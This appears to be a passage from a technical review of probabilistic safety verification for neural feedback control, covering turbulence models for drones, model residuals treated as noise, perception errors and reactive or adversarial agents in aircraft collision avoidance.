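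The US rule does use a probability for aircraft that respond to turbulence in a strongly nonlinear way. It sets the root-mean-square turbulence at 40% of the limit intensity and defines the limit load by how often the load exceeds it in that turbulence. In a linear Gaussian model, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations, which the load exceeds in one direction 0.6% of the time. This is the probability of exceeding the limit at a single moment in severe turbulence, not the probability that a flight fails.

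### Five levels of wind realism

Huang tested in simulation whether training in realistic wind makes a learned controller safer. The test used a 0.83 kg racing quadrotor drone whose four rotors can lift about four times its weight. A neural network set the speed of each rotor 30 times a second to keep the drone hovering at a height of 1 m.

Huang used five levels of wind: none, discrete 1-cosine gusts, statistical turbulence with a von Kármán spectrum, the same turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, and a large-eddy simulation, which computes the flow of air near the ground from the equations of fluid motion and models only the smallest eddies. Huang trained five networks at each level, with different random seeds, and flew every network ten times at each of the five levels, so each crash rate in the table comes from 50 flights. In the main comparison, the windy tests used a wind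 of 8 m/s.

| Trained in | Tested in no wind | Discrete gusts | Statistical turbulence | Turbulence with vortices | Large-eddy simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 6% | 6% | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Discrete gusts | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical turbulence | 8% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Turbulence with vortices | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-eddy simulation | 4% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

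The realism of the wind model made little difference for this drone. Networks did no better in the wind they had trained in than in other winds, and even those trained without wind crashed in only 10% of flights in the large-eddy simulation. The average position error was between 0.29 and 0.33 m throughout. A classical geometric controller, tuned once for this drone in calm air, never crashed.

Huang ranks training with discrete gusts first in every test, but the table does not support this. In three of the tests, networks trained with vortices had no crashes, while those trained with discrete gusts crashed in 2% of flights. Each difference is only one crash in 50 flights, which is far too small to establish a ranking.

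The results were probably similar because the drone had more thrust than it needed. An 8 m/s wind accelerates it by only about 0.5 m/s², and no learned controller reached the thrust limit. The same wind accelerates a 27 g drone by about 8 m/s². That drone's crash rates in statistical turbulence ranged from 36% for networks trained without wind to 58% for those trained with vortices. Huang concludes that realistic wind is worth more effort for drones that are more sensitive to it.

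The experiment shows that a strong drone can hover in kinds of wind it wasn't trained on, and that simulated gusts that take little compute may be enough to train it. It does not show that a certificate can use a noise law that takes equally little compute. Crash rates of a few percent depend mostly on common conditions, while a failure probability of one in a thousand or less may depend on rare gusts. Even with no crashes in 50 independent flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is 5.8%. Supporting the example loop's 0.068% at the same confidence level would take about 4,400 independent flights without a crash.

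The results also average over five networks, whereas a certificate applies to one. An average crash rate of 10% could mean that one network crashes in half its flights and the other four never crash.

The large-eddy simulation also does not establish how often extreme gusts occur. Huang replayed a single 600 s record, which contains about 165 independent samples of the wind near the drone, and warns that it may underrepresent rare extremes. The simulated horizontal gusts were also stronger at the drone's height, with a standard deviation of 1.15 m/s compared with 0.8 m/s for the statistical model at its nominal setting, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of realism.

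### Safety studies with Dryden turbulence

A few flight safety studies have included Dryden turbulence, and they treat its memory differently. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, simulated a jet descending between two mountain peaks with a faulty altimeter. They chose the Dryden model partly because it has an exact filter, and they kept the gust memory by simulating the filter's equations together with the aircraft's. To make very rare accidents appear often enough to count, their method saves simulated flights that have come close to the ground and continues them from there with fresh randomness, which requires the Markov property.

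The estimated probability of hitting the ground is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per flight with turbulence and 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ without it. The confidence interval for the first estimate extends by a factor of about 150 in each direction.

The interval does not cover errors in the assumed distributions, which could matter far more. In the simplest version, with no wind or turbulence, a collision requires an altitude error of roughly 1,400 feet and a pilot who takes more than 200 s to react. With a Gaussian altitude error that has a standard deviation of 100 feet, the estimated collision probability is 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation would raise it to about 10⁻⁷.

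In *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) studied an autopilot that had to keep an aircraft within 55 feet of its starting altitude for 50 seconds. They added a Dryden model to the aircraft's dynamics, so the gusts in each simulated run were correlated over time. They then scored each run by its smallest margin to the altitude limit and used a statistical model to predict the probability of staying within the limit for other initial orientations and inertias.

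Correlation within a run is not a problem here, because the score summarises the whole run and separate runs are independent. The method does assume that the scores are Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every setting. Extreme values, such as the smallest margin over 50 s, often have skewed distributions, so this assumption could distort estimates of small failure probabilities. Another example in the same paper uses Gaussian process noise as the disturbance, without a gust filter. Badings and colleagues also used Dryden gusts in a drone benchmark, covered in "Certificates computed from noise samples and recorded runs".

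Becker and Atkins simulated a small flying wing that steers by shifting an internal weight and spinning a wheel. Its controller plans 3 s ahead by solving an optimisation problem. The simulated wind kept the gust memory, but the controller's model had no turbulence. Over 25 runs at an airspeed of 15 m/s, the average tracking error was 1.04 m, compared with 0.17 m in calm air. The solver failed more often when the peak gust exceeded 20% of the airspeed. Becker and Atkins did not compute a safety probability. A certificate would also have to specify what the aircraft does when the solver finds no command.

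## Model error treated as random noise

Engineers rarely measure a noise law directly. They usually fit a model of the machine to logged data, use it to predict each next state, and subtract the prediction from the measured next state. The difference is the residual, and its spread becomes the noise law. *Fixed-Time Dynamic Landing of Quadrotors using Adaptive Unscented Kalman Filtering* (2026) uses the standard formulas. After k steps with residuals d₁, …, dₖ, its filter sets the mean and covariance of the noise to

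q = (1/k) Σ dⱼ,  Q = (1/k) Σ (dⱼ − q)(dⱼ − q)ᵀ.

A residual contains everything the model gets wrong, as well as the effect of gusts. If the model lacks an aerodynamic term, the same error comes back whenever the same state and control recur. A wrong mass or a bent propeller can push a vehicle the same way for months. These errors add up, but a proof that treats them as noise assumes an independent draw at every step, so that they mostly cancel.

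### Errors that recur with the state

Suppose a worn motor in the example loop delivers only half of each commanded correction. The true loop is then x' = 0.9x + w, but the engineer still predicts 0.8x, so the residual is 0.1x + w. Its standard deviation is 0.103, less than 3% above that of w alone, so a histogram of the residuals would hardly show the fault.

The state's standard deviation, however, rises from 0.167 to 0.229, because the extra term 0.1x always pushes the state away from zero. Late in the run, the state is outside ±0.75 with probability 0.11%. A certificate computed by treating the residuals as independent noise would give 0.0012%, about ninety times too low.

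The same mistake occurs with Gaussian processes, a common way to learn dynamics from data. A Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over possible functions f. The true f is the same at every step, but established prediction methods draw its value independently each time. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, illustrate the effect with the system

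x' = 0.95x + θ + w,

where θ is an unknown offset. They simulated 20,000 runs with θ fixed for each run and compared them with runs in which θ changed at every step. The fixed offset gave a much wider spread. In the long run, it adds 400 times its own variance to the state's variance, while a redrawn offset adds only about 10 times. The two versions give identical predictions one step ahead, so checking one-step predictions can't tell them apart.

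In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) found the same false independence assumption in earlier work on predicting trajectories and extended the analysis to continuous time.

### A fleet with hidden offsets

Now suppose an engineer pools residuals from a whole fleet and finds a standard deviation of 0.1, exactly as the example loop assumes. Half of the variance is ordinary noise. The other half is an offset b that differs between vehicles but never changes for any one of them:

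x' = 0.8x + b + n.

Both b and n are Gaussian with variance 0.005. If the engineer had logged only one vehicle, the offset would have appeared in the mean q. Across the fleet the offsets average to zero, so they appear in the covariance Q instead and look like noise.

The loop settles around b/(1 − 0.8) = 5b. Across the fleet, the offsets contribute 25 × 0.005 = 0.125 to the state's variance, and the noise contributes 0.005/0.36 = 0.0139. The state's standard deviation is √0.1389 = 0.373, compared with 0.167 under the assumed law. At any given step late in the run, a randomly chosen vehicle has a 4.4% probability of being outside ±0.75. Over 100 steps, about 17% of the vehicles fail, compared with the certificate's limit of 0.068% for the whole run.

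These failures are unevenly distributed. A vehicle with no offset is outside the limit at a late step with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A vehicle with an offset of 0.15 has an average state of exactly 0.75 and spends half its time outside the limit. About 3.4% of vehicles in the fleet have an offset at least that large.

With the limit at 3, the certified 11.1% bound still holds here, although its proof no longer applies. Even if the entire variance of 0.01 came from offsets, a vehicle could reach 3 only if its offset exceeded 0.6. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 2.8% of vehicles have such an offset, whatever the shape of the distribution.

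### When residuals can stand in for noise

The best argument for treating model error as random noise is that every model leaves something out, and some of what it leaves out behaves like noise. Small eddies around a propeller follow deterministic equations, but they may change completely many times between two control steps. When they do, their combined effect is nearly independent from one step to the next, so modeling it as random is better than ignoring it.

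Missing dynamics can be treated as random noise if they retain no memory from one time step to the next and have no average effect that depends on the state. Fast dynamics don't always meet these conditions. For example, a rotor that turns 100 times a second and shakes a sensor once per turn adds a constant offset to the measurements of a 50 Hz controller, because it completes exactly two turns between samples.

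A second argument is that extra noise in the model can cover small errors. In the fleet example, the engineer assumes a standard deviation of 0.1, while the noise within each vehicle is only 0.071. This difference covers any offset up to about 0.047, so the certified probability is correct for only half the fleet. Raising the assumed standard deviation to 0.224 would give the correct 4.4% at a late step, but the model would then predict that about 85% of runs fail, because it would spread the failures over all vehicles. Extra noise works well when the offsets are small compared with the noise and the safety limit leaves room for their accumulated effect.

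Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, tested the practice on a real quadrotor. They trained a neural network on about two minutes of piloted flight to predict the residual's distribution in each state. A safety filter then used that distribution's mean and covariance to keep the drone off the ground.

In the first experiment, the drone was dropped from about 2 m. The filter worked, but so did a simpler one whose network predicted only a single value for the residual. The model error in this test was nearly deterministic, so correcting the prediction was enough.

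In the second, the drone carried a 0.55 kg load on a cable, which the model did not include. The load's swing depended on where the drone had been, and neither filter could observe the swing, so the load's pull looked random given the drone's present state. The drone failed with the simpler filter but had no safety violations with the one that used the full distribution.

The second experiment shows that treating hidden dynamics as noise can make a controller safer, but not that the resulting failure probability is correct. A swinging load pulls in one direction for many control steps, but the theorem behind the filter assumes that the residual depends on the past only through the drone's state. The theorem's bound is also too loose to certify a failure probability below 81% for the two-second flights that Cosner and colleagues simulated. Their plot for the load experiment averages 14 drops.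 Even with no failures, that many drops would only rule out failure rates above 19% at 95% confidence.

### A bounded offset plus random noise

If an error may persist, the safer approach is to leave it out of the noise law and assume only that it lies within known limits. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2009), in *Safety Assessment for Stochastic Linear Systems using Enclosing Hulls*, study the continuous-time system

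dx/dt = Ax + u(t) + Cξ(t),

where ξ is white Gaussian noise and u(t) can take any value in a bounded set U. They assign no probabilities to the values in U, so u can represent a constant offset, a slow drift or any other continuous error that stays within the limits.

Each possible u gives a different probability density for the state. Althoff and colleagues compute an upper envelope, the enclosing probabilistic hull, which at every point is at least as high as all of these densities. The system is linear, so they can calculate the effects of u and ξ separately:

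1. They enclose everything that u can do to the state in a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments.
2. They compute the covariance that the noise gives the state.
3. They place the resulting Gaussian at every point of the zonotope and take the highest density at each location.
4. They integrate this envelope over the unsafe set to bound the probability of being there.

The envelope is not itself a probability density and can integrate to more than 1, so the bound is conservative, but it holds for every u. The method scales well because it needs no grid over the state space. For 500 time intervals, it took 0.72 seconds with 5 state variables and 29.1 seconds with 100. However, the envelope bounds the density at each instant, so a bound for a whole run needs a further argument. The method also requires linear dynamics, which a system with a neural controller generally does not have.

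In the example loop, an offset of at most β moves the average state by at most 5β, and the noise adds a standard deviation of 0.118. Adding up the tail probabilities as before gives a bound for each vehicle:

| Largest offset β | Share of the fleet within it | Failure bound, limit 0.75, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 33% | 0.0018% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.11% |
| 0.07 | 68% | 3.4% |
| 0.10 | 84% | No guarantee |

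The bound now applies to every vehicle within the limit on β, rather than to an average over the fleet. It also shows that no useful certificate covers the whole fleet, so the engineer has to improve the controller, move the limit or reject vehicles with large offsets.

Measuring each vehicle's offset is often the better solution. The average of 100 residuals from one vehicle estimates the offset b with a standard error of 0.0071. If the controller subtracts this estimate, the remaining offset exceeds 0.028 with probability 0.006%. When it does not, the failure probability is at most 0.0012%. The total failure probability is therefore below 0.008%, about a ninth of the originally certified value. This bound holds until wear or a repair changes the offset.

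A verifier for a neural feedback loop can treat the offset as an extra bounded input and require the expected-decrease condition to hold for every value of the offset. The supermartingale proof then works whether the offset is constant or changing. The margin argument from "How errors in the assumed noise law grow over many steps" takes less computation. An offset of size r shifts the noise law by a Wasserstein distance of r, so it reduces the certificate's margin by at most Kr.

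Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, apply the same separation to a drone whose mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can provide probabilities for the wind, but no comparable data exist for the mass. For each sampled disturbance, their method therefore computes a box containing the next states for all possible masses. It then uses the worst transition probabilities these boxes allow to choose a controller for a finite model of the drone.

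They compared this controller with one designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg, using almost no random noise to isolate the effect of the mass. When the true mass was at the edge of the range, the certified probability for the 1 kg controller was false for 6% of starting states. The robust controller's certified probability was correct for all of them, and stayed correct for masses somewhat outside the range. This method, too, assumes linear dynamics.

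### Residuals matched to the flight condition

An error that depends on the state does less harm if the model accounts for where it occurs. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* tests this idea on a simulated F-16 flying low and fast through a canyon. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues fitted a polynomial model to the aircraft's six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the forces and moments on it. They then removed the part of the residuals that varied systematically with the flight condition and stored the rest.

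When the safety filter simulates possible futures, it draws residuals recorded in similar flight conditions and adds them to the coefficients. The aircraft's speed then determines how much force each error produces. In 50 trials, 88% of flights were safe with the filter and 40% with the tracking controller alone. This comparison tests the whole filter, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from matching residuals to flight conditions.

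The 12% failure rate is higher than the 5% that the filter allows at each check. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers each check separately and assumes a verified backup controller. The F-16's backup controller was not verified.

A second test used a simulated racing car, with residuals from one-step predictions of its velocities and yaw rate. The test noise depended on the last five control inputs, but the filter's noise model used only the current one. A tolerance around the filter's noise distribution allowed for this mismatch. The filter raised the share of successful half laps from 76% to 92%.

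Matching residuals to the flight condition does not make them independent. The F-16 filter predicts 100 steps ahead, or about 3.3 seconds, and the polynomial's error may hardly change over that time. But the filter draws a new residual at each step, and the average of 100 independent draws is typically a tenth the size of a single draw. The filter's tolerance applies to the whole sequence of disturbances, so it can cover a lasting error. With Euclidean distances, however, a constant offset of b over T steps uses b√T of that tolerance, so a long prediction horizon leaves room for only a small offset.

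### Parameters drawn once per run

If an engineer does know how an error varies between vehicles, the simulation can draw the error once per run and keep it fixed. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, do this for test flights of aircraft whose aerodynamics are only partly known, drawing the matrices of a linear flight model at random before each simulated run. The pilot's inputs are fixed, so everything after that draw is deterministic.

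The manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands full rudder to one side for a second and then to the other. The flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Feldman and colleagues built a monitor that has to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that happens. It predicts the aircraft's motion from its last three observations, then checks whether the prediction is closer to examples from unsafe or safe runs.

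Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold by ranking a new case among past ones. If the new aircraft comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, each rank is equally likely. With N unsafe runs, the monitor can therefore guarantee any miss rate down to 1/(N + 1). The argument treats each whole run as one unit, so errors may persist within a run without affecting the guarantee.

With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the monitor can guarantee is about 2%. In tests on 500 new trajectories, repeated for ten training sets, the observed miss rate stayed below the chosen one. The monitor also gave fewer false alarms than the same method without the prediction step. A simpler alarm based on the predicted sideways acceleration did about as well, but requires an explicit formula for what counts as unsafe.

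The guarantee is an average over aircraft, so the monitor could miss every unsafe flight of one unusual design. The guarantee also depends on the range from which the simulation draws its parameters. A residual histogram cannot provide that range, because it does not separate differences between aircraft from changes during a flight.

In the example loop, drawing b once per vehicle gives the correct failure probability of about 17%. A proof can include b in the augmented state, as in the method of Mallik and Žikelić. Learned dynamics are harder because the unknown is a whole function. Hewing and colleagues sample this function by making each new value consistent with those already drawn in the same run. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of steps. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) describes approximations that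 need less computation, but an approximation without an error bound cannot support a certificate.

### Errors of a learned perception model

Many neural feedback loops get the state only from a second neural network, which uses camera images to estimate, for example, the distance to an obstacle. A common approach is to record how often this network makes each error in each state, then treat the errors as random. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses a table of these error probabilities. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) similarly samples a new visual environment at every step.

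But a trained network usually gives the same output for the same image. If a shadow on the runway causes an error now, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Low sun or a dirty lens can affect an entire run.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of lighting on a network that guides aircraft along a taxiway. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They compared separate error tables for the two conditions with a single pooled table, which amounts to redrawing the lighting at every step. For an aircraft that most likely starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, the worst-case probabilities of straying too far within 40 steps were:

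| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 30.7% |

If half of all runs were dark, the average would be 29%, close to the pooled figure. But the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one. Using a separate table for each lighting condition fixes this error, but Watson and colleagues still draw perception errors independently within each condition. A misleading shadow that persists could therefore invalidate the result.

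In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) avoid assigning probabilities to the lighting. They trained a small neural network, the world model, to generate the camera image for any given state and lighting. In their emergency braking test, a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle, and the lighting variable is the height of the sun. Each simulated training run had a fixed sun height between 0° and 90°, but the verifier allows any height in that range at every step.

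A proof under this assumption also covers the case where the sun does not move, so it does not depend on how perception errors are correlated through the lighting. But the verification must also include impossible runs, in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second, so some of the failures it finds may never occur on a real road.

Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, using 550 hours of GPU time. The other 1,825 were undecided, almost all because the verifier had not yet analysed them. These were the first reported results for this version of the test.

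The proof covers the generated images, not real camera images. The world model reproduced unseen simulated images better than an earlier generator with over 130 times as many parameters, but its average pixel error was still about 12% of the full brightness range. These errors are also residuals. The sun's height does not explain them, and they may recur whenever the car approaches a similar scene.

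Other methods bound the perception error directly. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes the worst sequence of errors within given limits. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) estimates such limits from data, using the largest error in each run for each region of the state space. An error that lasts for fifty frames therefore counts once, not as fifty independent observations.

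## Other agents that react to the controlled system

Drivers, pedestrians and pilots respond to the machines around them. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait on the kerb if the car speeds up. If a safety certificate treats the pedestrian's movements as noise with a fixed distribution, changing the car's controller can make that distribution wrong, even on the same street with the same people. Physical noise can also vary with the system's state, but a gust of wind doesn't change direction in response to a drone's turn.

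Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the pedestrian's next state as

y' = g(y, x, u, v),

where y is the pedestrian's present state, x and u are the car's state and control input, and the random variable v stands for the pedestrian's intentions. This makes the engineer's task circular. Recordings of pedestrians show how much room the car should leave, and the engineer designs a controller that leaves it. But the car now drives differently, so pedestrians behave differently, and the recorded margin may be wrong. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift. Other agents' behaviour can also change for outside reasons, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among them.

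In the example loop, such a reaction can be hard to detect in the data. The state is a vehicle's drift from its lane. Suppose the disturbance comes from a driver who resists three quarters of every correction, so that w = −0.75u + e. With u = −0.2x, the loop becomes x' = 0.95x + e. If e is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.090, the values of w late in a run are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, as the certificate assumes. However, the state's standard deviation is 0.289 instead of 0.167, and the probability that the state is beyond 0.75 at step 100 is 0.94%, compared with a certified bound of 0.068% for the whole run.

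Suppose the engineer doubles the correction to u = −0.4x and reuses the measured distribution of w. The model is then x' = 0.6x + w, and it predicts that x will be beyond 0.75 after many steps with probability two in a billion. But the driver also resists the stronger corrections, so the true loop is x' = 0.9x + e and the probability is 0.03%, more than 100,000 times the prediction. The standard deviation of w also rises from 0.1 to 0.109.

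### A collision bound for aircraft

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The controller is a set of small neural networks loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their decisions in a large table. Once a second, a network receives the relative altitude, both vertical speeds and the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. It issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". A separate network handles each possible previous advisory.

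Each second, the other aircraft, called the intruder, accelerates upward at g/8, accelerates downward at g/8 or keeps its vertical speed. Each option has probability one third, whatever the equipped aircraft does. The model's assumptions about the equipped aircraft are more cautious: it responds a second late and, after an alert, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

The method has three parts:

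1. It divides the states into cells and uses a neural network verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue in each cell. It keeps splitting cells with several possible advisories until they reach a minimum size.
2. It computes a collision probability for every cell by repeated updates. Each update assumes the worst possible advisory in the cell and, for each random outcome, the worst cell that the aircraft could reach.
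3. During this computation, it also splits cells where these worst-case choices make a large difference.

The third part is essential. In a simplified version where the intruder descends at a constant 90 feet per second, the bound was 100% without the third part and 2.7% with it.

In the full model, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 4.73% if both aircraft are in level flight and below 6.05% from any state. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The level-flight bound was close to estimates from simulation, so the verifier overestimates the risk under the assumed behaviour only slightly.

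The intruder in this model never reacts to the equipped aircraft, either through its pilot or through a collision avoidance system of its own. A pilot who accelerates upward at g/8 for ten seconds from level flight gains 200 feet and ends up climbing at 2,400 feet per minute. Under the assumed law, ten upward accelerations in a row have a probability of one in 59,000, but a pilot who has decided to climb would produce them routinely. If the equipped aircraft is also climbing, the two could collide. A pilot who descended instead would make a collision less likely, so the risk with reacting pilots could be above or below 4.73%.

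Later results on related networks also depend on what the intruder may do. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analysed larger networks for the same vertical task, with an intruder that stays in level flight. They left out the "clear of conflict" advisory and checked whether the networks could give advice that leads to a collision when correct advice would prevent one. The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend" but unsafe after each of the six other alerts, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions per alert. In one case, the system tells a climbing aircraft to reverse and descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found unsafe advice even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

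These results show that the average risk can be small even when the advice is wrong in many states. They do not contradict the bound of Katz and colleagues, because the networks are different and an unsafe state may be very unlikely.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) found that the networks they studied, which issue turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, were unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that only flies straight. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) computed every way an encounter could develop when both aircraft keep within fixed limits on their motion. Loosening those limits could lead to unsafe encounters. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a vertical encounter with five variables, none of which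 records how the intruder responds to the equipped aircraft.

### Three models and their certificates

To include another agent in a certificate, the engineer adds its state y to the system's state x. The barrier function becomes B(x, y), and the controller's output is u = π(x, y). In the table, x' is the system's next state and E is the expectation over the wind and the agent's randomness v.

| Other agent | Its next state | Condition in every safe state |
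|---|---|---|
| Random, ignores the system | g(y, v) | E[B(x', g(y, v))] ≤ B(x, y) + c |
| Random, reacts to the system | g(y, x, u, v) | E[B(x', g(y, x, u, v))] ≤ B(x, y) + c |
| Opponent that chooses an action d from a set D | g(y, d) | max over d in D of E[B(x', g(y, d))] ≤ B(x, y) + c |

With the usual conditions on B, each row bounds the failure probability over N steps by B(x₀, y₀) + cN. For a reach-avoid supermartingale, −ε replaces +c.

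**Agents that ignore the system.** Mazouz and colleagues study moving obstacles that belong in the first row, because a fixed map determines each obstacle's next position from its current one. They note that their certificate on the joint state extends to obstacles that move at random. The same proof would work if the map also depended on x, because the joint state would still have the Markov property. Their time-varying certificate takes less computation because it leaves the obstacles out of the state, but the unsafe set at every step must be known in advance, and an engineer can't list a pedestrian's future positions if they depend on what the car does.

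**Agents that react at random.** A reaction model depends on the control input u, so the engineer can reuse it to certify a new controller if the model is accurate for control inputs the old controller never used. The agent's state y must also include whatever the agent remembers. For example, if pedestrians take more risks after a long wait, y must include the waiting time. Data on reactions are scarce for new kinds of traffic. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites an encounter model for urban air mobility learned from experts' preferences.

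If the other agent is an opponent, the engineer needs only a list of its possible actions, not their probabilities. The opponent may remember the whole run, plan ahead and choose at random. Whatever it does, the expected next value of B given the history is at most the maximum over D, so the supermartingale proof still works. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) proves a similar bound for two-player games, provided that the condition on the expected next value holds after every history of play.

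If the maximum is outside the expectation, the opponent has to act before it sees the next gust. If the opponent can see the gust first, the maximum belongs inside the expectation, which makes the condition stricter.

*A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control* (Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues) assumes that the opponent sees the control input before acting. This assumption is conservative when an engineer is still designing the controller, because a controller that chose its input at random might do better against an opponent who could not see the choice. It is not conservative when verifying a finished network, since an opponent who knows the state can compute the network's output anyway.

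One of their examples shows how much assuming a fixed probability distribution for an opponent's actions can overstate the probability of success. The state doubles at each step, and the controller, the opponent and uniform random noise each add a number between −1 and 1. The controller tries to bring the state within 0.25 of zero in one step. Starting between 0.25 and 0.5, it succeeds with probability 12.5% against the best opponent. If the opponent's number were drawn uniformly at random, that probability would be 23.4%, close to the 25% it would be with no opponent.

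Ding and colleagues also applied the method to two aircraft that fly at the same constant speed and can each go straight, turn left or turn right. The second aircraft chooses its turns to cause a conflict, while the wind is random and spatially correlated, as in Hu and Prandini's model. They mapped the starting positions from which the first aircraft can keep the probability of coming within 5 nautical miles below 1% for 2.5 minutes, whatever the second does. They computed the map on a grid of about 715,000 points with no bound on the grid's error, so it is approximate and does not certify the 1% limit.

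### An opponent in the example loop

Suppose an opponent chooses the disturbance in the example loop and always pushes outward with size 0.16. This is 1.6 standard deviations of the assumed noise, a size that independent noise reaches or exceeds in 11% of steps, so no single push would look suspicious. After k steps the state is

0.16 × (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8ᵏ⁻¹) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8ᵏ),

which passes 0.75 at step 13. Independent noise would produce 13 pushes of at least this size in one given direction with probability of about 4 in 10¹⁷.

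| Source of the disturbance | Failure within 100 steps, limit 0.75 | Failure within 100 steps, limit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | At most 0.068% | At most 11.1% |
| Driver who resists three quarters of each correction | At least 0.94% | At most 9.0% |
| Opponent with pushes of up to 0.16 | Certain, if it always pushes outward | Impossible |

The last row depends heavily on the largest push allowed. With pushes of at most 0.15, the state can approach 0.75 but never reach it, so the loop is always safe. At 0.16, the opponent can make the loop fail every time. The original independent noise exceeds 0.15 in 13% of steps, so a worst-case analysis could not certify the loop at 0.75 under any realistic limit on the noise, even though the true failure probability under that noise is only about 0.05%.

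The failure bound also depends on the choice of certificate. For the limit of 3 and pushes of up to 0.16, the barrier x²/9 gives a bound of 79%, although the state can never exceed 0.8. A second barrier is 0 up to |x| = 0.8 and then rises linearly to 1 at |x| = 3. No permitted push can increase this barrier, which proves that failure is impossible.

### The airship

Using worst-case verification, Teuber and colleagues found a flaw that simulation had missed. They trained a neural network to steer an airship around obstacles in a wind field with uniformly random turbulence. After 1.4 million training steps, the airship completed a 30,000-step evaluation run without crashing.

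Teuber and colleagues then verified the network in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about programs that control physical processes. Earlier work had analysed the problem as a game between the airship and the wind. They turned this analysis into a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are safe in each state, and proved the envelope safe. They then derived from it a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. If the network meets this condition in every relevant state, the safety proof applies to the whole loop for unlimited time.

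The network failed the check because it chose potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. After 4.1 hours, the verifier had produced 72 concrete regions of counterexamples. The simulation had missed the problem because only particular sequences of turbulence expose it, and random sampling almost never generates them.

The result does not give a crash probability. Crashes might be extremely rare if the real turbulence followed the simulator's law, but 30,000 steps without a crash are weak evidence of this. Even if every step were an independent trial, this many steps would rule out only crash rates above one in 10,000 steps at 95% confidence. Real gusts also last for many steps, so a harmful sequence may be much more common outdoors than in the simulator. Although wind does not plan, treating it as an opponent protects against correlations that the noise law leaves out.

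### Choosing between a worst case and a fixed law

The main objection to worst-case models is that a system can fail verification because of behaviour that almost never happens. Katz and colleagues raise this objection against earlier analyses of collision avoidance. If the limits on acceleration are loose enough, some sequence of accelerations by the two aircraft probably leads to a collision, and the system then fails the analysis however unlikely that sequence is. A controller designed for the worst case may also be too cautious to use, like a car that never pulls out because another driver might deliberately hit it.

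A fixed assumption can be just as misleading, even in a proof that involves no probability. Teuber and colleagues also verified a cruise controller that follows another car, and proved it safe for trips of any length, except in a small region at very short distances. The proof assumes the car in front keeps a constant speed. When both cars have the same speed, any positive gap counts as safe, so the proof does not rule out a collision if the front car brakes.

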